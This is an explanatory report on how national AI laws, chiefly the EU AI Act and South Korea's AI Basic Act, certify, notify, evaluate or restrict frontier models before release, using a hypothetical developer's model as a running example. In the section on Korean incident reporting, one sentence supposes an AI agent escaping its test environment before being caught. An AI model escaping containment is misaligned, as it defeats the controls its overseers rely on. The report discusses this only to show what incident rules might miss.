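# Certification and release limits for high-capability AI models under national AI laws

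## How a law can act on an AI model before its release

Several governments now regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models, and some of their rules apply before a model's public release. The debate is mostly about two instruments, certification and release limits. Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a model or a developer meets a set standard. A release limit restricts when, how or to whom a developer may release a model. Much of the law in the United States and the European Union is milder than either, requiring, for example, that a company publish an account of how it handles danger.

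An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer adjusts during training and stores in what is effectively a single file. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, from translation to programming, and a frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability. Each law defines the frontier group differently, and the terms for the danger also vary. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the list of definitions in the European Union's main AI statute, uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm, such as harm to public health or security, that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. US laws and bills use "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of many deaths or very large damage. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, the current US texts set the threshold at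 50 or 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage.

A bill binds nobody until a legislature passes it, and a company can decline to join a voluntary scheme, although both can read much like statutes. American state laws are also uncertain because Congress can override them with a federal law, which is called pre-emption.

### From training to release

A hypothetical company, Alder, starts training a model called Heron in January, finishes in April and wants to sell access to it from 1 July.

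A law can apply to Heron as early as training. Alder might have to report the training run, protect the weights from theft, or get permission before training starts. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for licensing, gave two reasons for regulating this early. First, a model can leak or be stolen before any release. Second, a developer may never release a model widely, and may instead use it to create intellectual property that the developer distributes by other means. Theft matters because, as *Certified Safe* (2024) notes, whoever has the weights is in the same position as if they had trained the model, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

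Developers can test unfinished versions of a model, so testing overlaps with training. The basic tool is the capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do a given thing, such as find and exploit software flaws. A law can require such tests, list the dangers they must cover, and specify who runs them and who sees the results. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act lists duties for models with systemic risk, including evaluation by standardised protocols and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

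By May, Alder may already be using Heron to write its own software. This is internal use, meaning that the developer uses a model inside the company before releasing it or without ever doing so. Regulators have little oversight at this stage. They can see traces of a public release, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that they have no reliable way to find out for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. It is also unclear how far the law covers internal use, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats this as an open question in Europe. The preamble of the EU AI Act exempts a company's own model when it is used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It then adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties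 because of the harm they could do, so the most capable models cannot count on that exemption. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and a company might describe much of its internal use that way. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) identifies a possible basis for coverage in the Act's phrase "putting into service", which includes supply for a developer's own use. However, the phrase applies to AI systems, meaning the working products that companies build around models, so it may not cover a model on its own.

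Next, Alder might give Heron to a few dozen security firms. Anthropic chose a similarly restricted release in April 2026 for Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Lawmakers have to decide whether such limited access counts as a release. Under the EU AI Act, the relevant event is "placing on the market", the first time a developer supplies a model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of business, whether paid or free. On a plain reading, supplying Heron to Alder's first European pilot customer would count.

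Public release usually means access over the internet, through a chat website or an API (a connection that lets other companies' programs send requests to the model). The weights stay on computers that Alder controls, so Alder can still alter Heron, cut off a customer or shut the model down entirely. An authority with the right powers can order it to do any of these.

Those measures stop working once Alder releases Heron as an open-weight model, because anyone can then download the parameters and nobody can recall the copies. Any effective legal check therefore has to come before release. The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but the European Commission notes that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

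### Compute, capability and company size

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity receives more scrutiny. For frontier models, the quantity is usually the amount of computation, measured capability or the size of the company.

Computing work is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation in the number format that computers use for decimals. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, including later training stages where a law counts them. The similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second, which is a measure of speed. A data centre that performs 10^20 operations per second needs a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. A compute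 threshold is the amount of training compute at which a legal rule starts to apply to a model, commonly 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

A capability threshold applies a law to a model based on what tests show the model can do. Heron might come under such a law because it can break into a well-defended network, however little computing went into building the model. A developer threshold depends on the company's size, such as its revenue or its spending on AI.

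| Threshold | When Alder knows where it stands | Who outside Alder could check |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before January, from the training budget | Whoever runs or monitors the data centre |
| Capability | April or later, with hints from unfinished versions | A tester with access to Heron |
| Developer size | Before January, from the accounts | Anyone with access to the accounts |

A threshold can trigger a duty only once the thing it measures is known. If a law covers only models that pass a certain hacking test, it can't easily require Alder to seek permission before training, because there is no test result yet. Compute and company size are known early, but compute is only a proxy for danger, and company size is a less direct one. Bommasani and colleagues warn that generic size rules can miss small firms with powerful models (their example is the Chinese company DeepSeek) and cover large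 firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. They also describe a fourth kind of threshold, based on a model's impact, such as its number of commercial users. This is little use for a check before release, because the number is known only afterwards. Some laws combine thresholds; California's uses both compute and revenue.

### How far outsiders come in

Suppose Heron is over every threshold. What Alder has to do before 1 July depends on how much outside involvement the law demands.

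The published self-assessment is at the weak end of the range. Alder writes a safety framework, which sets out its own rules for finding, judging and reducing severe risks from its models. It assesses Heron under those rules and publishes the framework, perhaps with parts blacked out. CSIS compared nine statutes, bills, codes and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026 and found these basic elements in all of them. No outsider has to approve, or even read, the result before launch.

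Notification means that Alder must also tell an authority. Under *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will meet it. Since Alder can work out Heron's compute from its budget, the notification could be due before training starts. Alder may argue in the notification that Heron, despite its size, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. Article 52 does not require Alder to delay the launch while the Commission decides.

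If a law requires access for government testers, Alder has to give them a working version of Heron some weeks before July and keep engineers free to answer questions. In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements for such testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for early access. Even if testers find something alarming, the company can still launch the model unless another rule gives the finding legal force.

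An audit is an outside check of whether a developer follows its own safety framework or the law. The auditor reviews Alder's records, so the audit depends on Alder having kept adequate ones. Illinois has enacted a law requiring developers to use outside assessors. If audits are annual, Heron may be on sale for months before anyone examines how Alder decided to launch it.

In model certification, an outside body tests Heron itself against a written standard and issues or refuses a certificate. Some American proposals would give this kind of work to independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to assess frontier developers. Depending on the law, a refusal may prevent Alder from launching Heron or only deny it some advantage, such as a defence in court.

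At the strong end is pre-release approval, under which Alder may not release Heron until an authority has agreed. *Certified Safe* sets out how this could work, with US aircraft certification as the pattern:

1. Before January, Alder applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the timetable, the capabilities it expects at each point and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator writes down what Heron must satisfy, item by item, and Alder proposes an experiment for each item.
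3. After April, Alder runs the experiments and the regulator verifies them.
4. If Heron passes, the regulator issues a "deployment card" with the conditions of legal use and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes six to ten months to review a new drug. If Alder applied for a final decision on 1 May and the AI regulator took as long, Heron would go on sale between November and the following March.

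The aircraft comparison depends on a complete list of requirements and on experiments that reliably show each one is met. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that neither exists yet for general-purpose models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) raises the same problem for outside assessment in general. It says that evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure remain notoriously hard to build, and that experts disagree on which risks matter most.

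That difficulty bears on the choice between certifying the company and certifying the model, which discussions of "certified AI" often blur. A certificate for Alder's procedures would cover things like its security, its record-keeping, the tests it runs and who inside the company can veto a launch. It would still apply when Alder develops the model after Heron. But Alder can follow good procedures exactly and still release something dangerous if its tests miss the relevant ability. A certificate for Heron is closer to what the public wants to know, but it covers only the version that the assessors examined. If Alder retrains Heron in August or connects it to new tools, someone has to decide whether the certificate still applies. EU rules for ordinary AI products use the term "substantial modification" for a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. It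 would be hard to decide which changes qualify when a developer updates its model constantly. Given the current state of testing, an assessor can probably vouch for a company's procedures with more confidence than for a model.

### Four ways to hold a model back

Whether anyone can keep Heron off the market is a separate question from how closely outsiders examine it. Government testers may have full access to the model but no power to stop a launch, and a court with that power may never have seen the model.

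A standing prohibition forbids developers to release any model that the law defines as unsafe. It does not require anyone to inspect Heron before release. Alder decides for itself whether Heron is safe enough, and a regulator or court may disagree later, possibly after Heron has caused harm.

A waiting period sets a fixed number of days between filing and launch, and Alder may launch when it ends unless the authority objects. American drug law offers a precedent. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a common drug, killed more than a hundred people. The manufacturer's laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its safety. A 1938 statute gave the FDA 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962. Under such a deadline, delay favours the company, and an understaffed regulator can miss its chance to object. Pre-release approval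 reverses this, because the product stays off the market until the authority approves it.

An order against one model applies only to the model it names and leaves others unaffected. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, for example, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall is meant to get the model back from those who have it or to disable it. No order is made until officials know enough about the model to act.

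A law can restrict who may use a model without banning it for everyone. On 12 June 2026, the US government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had already limited access to Mythos in April by withholding it from general release, but that was the company's choice rather than a legal restriction.

### High-risk uses and high-capability models

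Product-safety law traditionally starts with a product's intended purpose. The maker of a medical device, for example, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it, in which the maker or an outside body shows that the device meets the legal requirements. The EU applied this approach to AI systems that it classes as "high-risk", a term that can be mistaken for a reference to frontier models.

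Under the European Commission's text of *Article 6* of the AI Act, a system is high-risk either because of its intended use or because it is a product, or the safety component of one, that must undergo outside assessment under existing product law. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists medical devices and toys among the products, and employment, education and law enforcement among the sensitive areas. The European Commission gives the example of software that evaluates job candidates and influences which of them employers see. Among the systems on the list of sensitive uses, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessment body, according to a July 2026 EU regulation that amended the Act. The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

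Heron does not fit this scheme because it has no single intended use. A crude program that ranks CVs can be high-risk, but Heron, which might be able to break into a power company's network, is not high-risk in this sense until somebody builds it into a hiring tool or a medical device. Even then, an assessment of the hiring tool would focus on hiring. The AI Act therefore covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, and its definition of conformity assessment refers only to the requirements for high-risk systems.

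A law aimed at the model itself has to specify which models it covers, who outside the company, if anyone, must check a model before release, and who can stop the release. Product law could leave these matters to the product's intended use.

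## The European Union: a compute presumption and a power to withdraw models

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, became law in 2024. Its chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updates. The chapter does not require a licence. A developer notifies the Commission that it has, or will have, a very capable model, assesses the risks itself and may then release the model. The Commission can intervene through its AI Office, and national regulators have no competing authority over these models. The rules apply to any company that supplies a model in the Union, wherever it is based.

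### Which models count

The heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The definitions reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024) describe these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The basic legal test is therefore a relative capability threshold, which rises whenever somebody builds a more capable model. Technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, are supposed to show whether a model meets it.

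A developer would struggle to apply that test with certainty, so Article 51 also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has issued guidelines on which computing to count, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with binding force. The FLOP figure is only evidence of capability. A model trained with less can still have high-impact capabilities, and its developer then has the same duties. According to the Act's preamble, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

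The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of a training run of this size at tens of millions of euros. It added that a handful of companies were then developing models with systemic risk, and that this could change. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold will cover more developers, including some well behind the leaders.

The Commission can also designate a model that the presumption misses. It may act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. It has to find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include:

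- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- results on benchmarks, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach, including the number of registered users.

The annex's second presumption concerns reach. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union. A model could therefore be designated because many firms depend on it, even if its abilities are ordinary. This criterion cannot be used before a model's first release, when it has no users. Whether the other criteria work as a test of capability is a separate question, and the Commission's Joint Research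 Centre has been studying how to classify models.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

Article 52 sets the two-week deadline for notification and requires the developer to include the information that shows the condition is met. If the Commission learns of a model that its developer has not reported, it may designate the model.

A developer that wants to contest the classification has to send its arguments with the notification. It must show that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. Alder might argue that an experimental method wasted most of Heron's training compute and left it far behind the leading models. The burden of proof is on Alder, and Heron keeps its classification if the arguments fail.

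The timing makes this harder. Suppose Alder settles on a budget of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 November and plans to start training in January. The notification is due by 15 November, before Alder can have any test results for Heron. A developer could try to raise the point again once it has results, but Article 52 provides for reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated. Their developers can apply six months after the decision, with objective, detailed and new reasons, and again six months after each refusal.

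The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### Changing the 10^25 figure

The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament by adopting a "delegated act", a piece of secondary law made under a power that the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) have given it. Article 51 requires it to do so when a change is necessary to keep up with the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. These two developments may well call for opposite changes. There is reason to lower the threshold when better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computing, and to raise it when cheaper computing brings unremarkable models over the line.

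The Commission does not appear to have used the power. The official consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25, and the amendments passed that month in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change Article 51. They restated the procedure for delegated acts, which gives Parliament and the Council three months to object and allows them to extend that period by three more. Unless both said early that they would not object, an act adopted in early December 2026 could not take effect before March 2027.

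### What a developer must do before release

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some paperwork. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 then adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

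1. Evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it.
3. Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
4. Maintain adequate cybersecurity.

The standards in Article 55 are broad. It does not specify what level of danger is too high, how many tests are enough, or how long before a launch a developer must finish them, and it does not mention outside testers.

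Article 55(2) of the Act gives developers three ways to show compliance. They can follow a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Until such a standard exists, they can rely on a code of practice. They can also demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity, meaning that the developer is treated as compliant unless shown otherwise. No developer can currently claim that presumption for a frontier model. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026.

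Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts submitted to the Commission on 10 July 2025. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) calls the code a voluntary compliance mechanism. The code's safety chapter applies to signatories whose models have systemic risk.

Under the Code, a signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework and gives the AI Office access to it. For each model, it also writes a Model Report, which covers what the model can do, how the signatory assessed the risks, which safeguards it chose, and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is due at the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The signatory can launch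 the model before the AI Office has read the report.

The Code also calls for independent external evaluators, with two exceptions. A signatory can forgo them for a particular risk if it can show that the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. It can also forgo them if it searched early and openly for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The second exception is understandable because few organisations can do this work, but it means that a shortage of evaluators does not delay a release.

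Commitment 8 of the Code requires a signatory to assign four responsibilities within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The signatory must give the people responsible adequate staff, money, information and computing power, and must describe the arrangement in its framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis published in October, more than a year after the experts finished the Code, identifies the division of responsibilities as the measure that most needs clarification.

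Developers do not need approval or a certificate to release a frontier model in the European Union, whether they have signed the Code or refused to. Even a model that the Commission has designated as a systemic risk can go on sale without the Commission's consent if the developer meets its duties.

### The certificate that some high-risk systems need

The Act's procedure for outside certification is in its chapter on high-risk systems. The assessors are "notified bodies", private or public organisations that a national authority has found competent and reported to the Commission. Their work can include testing, certification and inspection.

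Among high-risk systems, outside assessment can be required only for biometric systems and for regulated products such as medical devices, whose manufacturers follow the procedure in the existing product law. Where that law lets manufacturers that have applied harmonised standards assess their own products, they keep that option if they have also applied standards, or the Commission's substitutes for them, that cover all the AI requirements. Under the 2026 amendments, adding a high-risk AI component to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body.

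The same amendments gave the AI Office a certifying role for some AI systems, but it has none for frontier models. If Alder builds an emotion-recognition tool for market researchers on top of Heron, and the tool requires outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for having it assessed before launch. The Commission must assign the assessment to a notified body, and Alder pays for it. Heron itself needs no such assessment, although the tool runs on it and Heron may be able to do far more damage.

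None of this applies in practice yet, because the high-risk rules have been postponed. Most of them were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation entered into force six days earlier and delayed the rules for sensitive uses by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for regulated products by a year. Its preamble gives late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies for high-risk standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

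The delay also lets more systems qualify for a transitional exemption. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new dates is exempt from the rules until its maker significantly changes the design, and one lawfully sold unit extends the exemption to later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The amendments did not postpone the duties for frontier models, and they left the articles on evaluations, withdrawals and fines unchanged. Their one change to codes of practice is that the Commission can no longer approve a code through an implementing act and instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the preamble, codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity.

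### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The main enforcement powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, Article 93 and *Article 101*.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand the developer's documentation and any further information | It needs the material to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Examine the model itself or through independent experts | The information it gathered is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks |
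| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance steps, safeguards, or a restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently |

The Commission begins an evaluation by consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and must state its reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusal. Detailed rules followed on 10 August 2026. They include provisions on the means of access, the selection of experts and the developer's procedural rights, according to *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), an online edition of the rules from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. According to the law firm CMS, the draft would have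 let the Commission require access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. Such access matters because an evaluator who can only send requests through an API sees the model with its safeguards on. With the weights, an evaluator can try to remove the safeguards and measure what the model can do without them.

Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not address pre-release evaluation. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer might well resist a request made before release. Either way, an evaluation is an investigation that the Commission chooses to open for a stated reason, and a model does not have to pass one to go on sale.

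Under Article 93, the Commission can only "request" that a developer withdraw a model, but under Article 101 it can fine a developer that fails to comply. The Commission can request safeguards only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. Article 93 does not repeat this condition for withdrawal, so read literally, it lets the Commission request this harsher measure without having evaluated the model. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, because a withdrawal request must be necessary and appropriate.

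Before requesting anything, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This will probably be the usual outcome, because it lets both sides avoid a court case. The article sets no timetable for these steps and provides no fast track for emergencies.

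The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million. A developer with €40 billion in turnover faces a fine of up to €1.2 billion. For a start-up with €50 million, the €15 million limit is nearly a third of turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to be heard. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments made under a code of practice, which is one reason to sign the Code. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

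The AI Office has stronger enforcement powers over finished AI systems than over models. Under the 2026 amendments, it supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as the big developers' chatbots. For these systems, its officials can enter business premises in the Union, copy records and seal rooms, and the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, include no right to enter premises. An inspection of a chatbot could still reveal a lot about the underlying model, but its legal purpose would have to be to enforce the rules for systems.

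Since July 2026 the Commission has also run a complaints channel where downstream providers, the companies that build products on somebody else's model, can report suspected breaches by the model's developer. The Commission's enforcement powers are nearly untried. In October, Euronews described its inquiries into incidents at AI laboratories as a first enforcement test. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December.

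### Too heavy, or too late

Companies have mostly objected that the rules are uncertain and burdensome. Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The usual reply is correct that the Code is voluntary and that a company can show compliance in another way, but that company then has to build its own case and wait for the Commission to assess it. Meta's claim that the Code goes beyond the Act also has some basis, because the Code mentions external evaluators and Article 55 does not. However, Article 55 is so general that any usable guidance would have to add to it.

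In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments are "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. The European Commission defended the amendments by arguing that a staggered start lets it learn from the first rules to apply, and that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems that needed fixing. The slow work on standards gives Raposo's argument some force. If most of the standards are still missing in late 2027, the EU will face the same choice again. The criticism applies much less to frontier models, whose developers are few and rich and already do a lot of this testing.

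Civil-society groups have made the opposite complaint. The Future Society, a non-profit that helped draft the Code, objected that the AI Office receives the key information about a model's risks only once the model is on the market. The notification under Article 52 may reach the Commission months before a launch, which gives it time to ask questions, but the notification only has to show that the model meets the condition for systemic risk. It need not include any test results on cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a notification sent before training couldn't include them.

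How much this matters depends on how Alder releases Heron. If Alder keeps the model on its own computers, the Commission can read the Model Report in the weeks after launch, open an evaluation and have the model withdrawn. The harm is then limited to what users did before the withdrawal. If Alder publishes the weights, a withdrawal does not remove the copies already downloaded. The Commission would have to identify the danger and act before launch, but the Act does not give it a set period to do so.

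## South Korea, Vietnam and Japan: three different national statutes

South Korea, like the EU, uses training compute to identify the largest models, but its threshold is ten times higher and has a different legal effect. Vietnam's law has no compute threshold but requires a conformity assessment before some systems go into use. Japan's law neither sets a threshold nor requires certification.

### South Korea: three conditions at once

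South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. According to *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, from the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. It can therefore apply to a foreign developer with no Korean office. The Act exempts AI built and used only for defence or national security.

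The duties for very large models are in Article 32. The Act left the amount of computing to a presidential decree, which the president signed on 21 January 2026, a day before the Act took effect, as Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* records. The decree set the figure at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and added two further conditions. BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, sets out all three in a submission to the Korean science ministry:

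1. The cumulative compute used in training reaches 10^26 FLOP.
2. The developer built the AI, and operates it, with state-of-the-art technology.
3. The AI risks broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety and basic rights.

South Korea's Article 32 applies only to models that meet every condition. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside it however dangerous the model is, whereas the European Commission can designate a model below its own compute threshold. A developer whose model is above the South Korean threshold can still argue that it is no longer state of the art or poses no broad risk. The state-of-the-art condition will probably matter more over time, because it could exempt older models that were once at the frontier.

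The Korean and European laws both set a compute threshold for large models and define a separate class for sensitive uses. Some press coverage of the launch misleadingly contrasted the two, describing the Korean law as based on computing and the European one as based on uses.

A company with a covered model must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the model's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must then send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, according to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. The ministry published guidelines on how to do this on the day the Act took effect, but Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* describes them as a reference document. Article 32 requires the company to submit its results but not to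 wait for the minister's approval before release.

It is doubtful whether Article 32 covered any models at first. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reported in January 2026 that South Korea believed no current model qualified. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* said the technical thresholds would reach only a very limited set of advanced models. The government does not appear to have updated its view. Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the January position is weak evidence about whether any model qualified in December, although the second and third conditions leave the ministry room to maintain that position.

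The compute figure has not changed. The government approved a revised decree on 14 July 2026, but MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) describes changes to public procurement, support for vulnerable groups and research institutes, and does not mention compute. BSA still gave 10^26 as the current figure on 24 August.

### Which computing counts, and who answers for it

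BSA was commenting on a draft notice that would set detailed, binding requirements under the broad terms of Article 32. The ministry had already drafted a safety notice to accompany the draft decree before the Act took effect, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The provisions below come from the August 2026 draft and will not be binding unless the ministry adopts it.

The draft counts all computing related to training, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). A company may exclude computing that did not "substantially contribute" to the model's actual performance. BSA objects that the draft does not define this phrase. It is hard to say whether an abandoned training run contributed if its failure taught engineers how to make the next run work.

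The draft also puts the full Article 32 duties on any company that brings a model within the rules by substantially modifying it. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and another company adds 10^25 FLOP of further training, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. If the model meets the other two conditions, the second company has to assess risks from the model's whole life, including training it had no part in. The first developer has no duties under Article 32, although it did about nine-tenths of the training.

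BSA argues that this gives the job to the party that knows least, because a company that fine-tunes a model does not automatically get access to the original training data or test results. This is a good objection, but BSA's remedy would limit the second company's duty to risks that its own changes create. The first developer would still be below the threshold, so nobody would have to assess the original model's dangers. A better rule might require the first developer to share what it knows.

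Incident reporting is the other main dispute. Under the draft, a company must report a safety incident within 24 hours of learning of it. From that report, it has seven days to describe its first response and fifteen days to explain the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a recurrence. Incidents include any case in which a risk to life, physical safety or basic rights materialises because of an AI failure. BSA points out that basic rights under the Korean constitution include privacy, property and freedom of occupation, so a fairly minor error could count. It adds that companies might respond by assessing fewer risks.

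BSA would rather limit reports to concrete harms such as death, serious injury or major property damage. That would make the duty clearer, but it could exclude near misses, such as an AI agent that escapes a test environment and is caught before it does damage. BSA also wants the reporting period to start only once a company has confirmed an incident, with no fixed deadline for the final report. These two changes would let the company largely set its own timetable.

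The scheme may change again. In March 2026 the ministry set up a study group to look for improvements to the Act. BSA, which is a member, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right measure, and whether the duties should attach to models or to the finished systems that companies build from them, which the Act leaves unclear.

### High-impact AI and voluntary certification

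South Korea calls its category for sensitive uses "high-impact AI". According to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, the category covers systems of any model size that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights and are used in a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, the assessment of schoolchildren, and judgments about individuals such as hiring and lending decisions.

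A company must check in advance whether its product is high-impact, and may ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, the company must have plans for managing risk and for explaining the system's results, take measures to protect users, provide human supervision, and keep records for five years. An assessment of the effects on fundamental rights is optional, but government agencies must give priority to products that have had one.

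Sources disagree on how many products belong to the class. In January, Asia News Network reported the government's view that no domestic service yet qualified, because the class meant fully automated systems. The government saw self-driving vehicles at level 4 or above as a possible future case. Shin & Kim, by contrast, use recruitment and loan screening as ordinary examples. In November, 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* that critics still found it unclear which duties fall on whom.

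Article 30 covers certification under a heading that the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) translates as "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness". It lets the ministry help private bodies that voluntarily run such schemes, and asks providers of high-impact AI only to make an effort to obtain certification beforehand. A company without a certificate may be at a disadvantage when it sells to the government, but it can still sell. Article 30 also does not require certification to release a large model.

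### Orders, small fines and a year of grace

Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate suspected breaches, demand data and, unlike the European Commission when it enforces its rules on models, inspect a company's premises. If the ministry confirms a breach, it can order the company to stop and correct it.

Such an order depends on a breach of the Act. The ministry can order a developer to submit a missing risk assessment, for example. A breach is harder to identify if the developer submitted a thorough assessment of a dangerous model and then released the model. The ministry might argue that the developer failed to reduce the risks enough, but the Act gives it no separate power to withdraw a model because the model is dangerous.

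The fines are also very small, at most 30 million won (about $21,000). The Future of Privacy Forum lists three grounds for them: disobeying an order, failing to tell users that they are dealing with high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a required local representative. Breaching the safety duties in Article 32 is not one of these grounds, so a developer that does so risks a fine only if it then disobeys an order.

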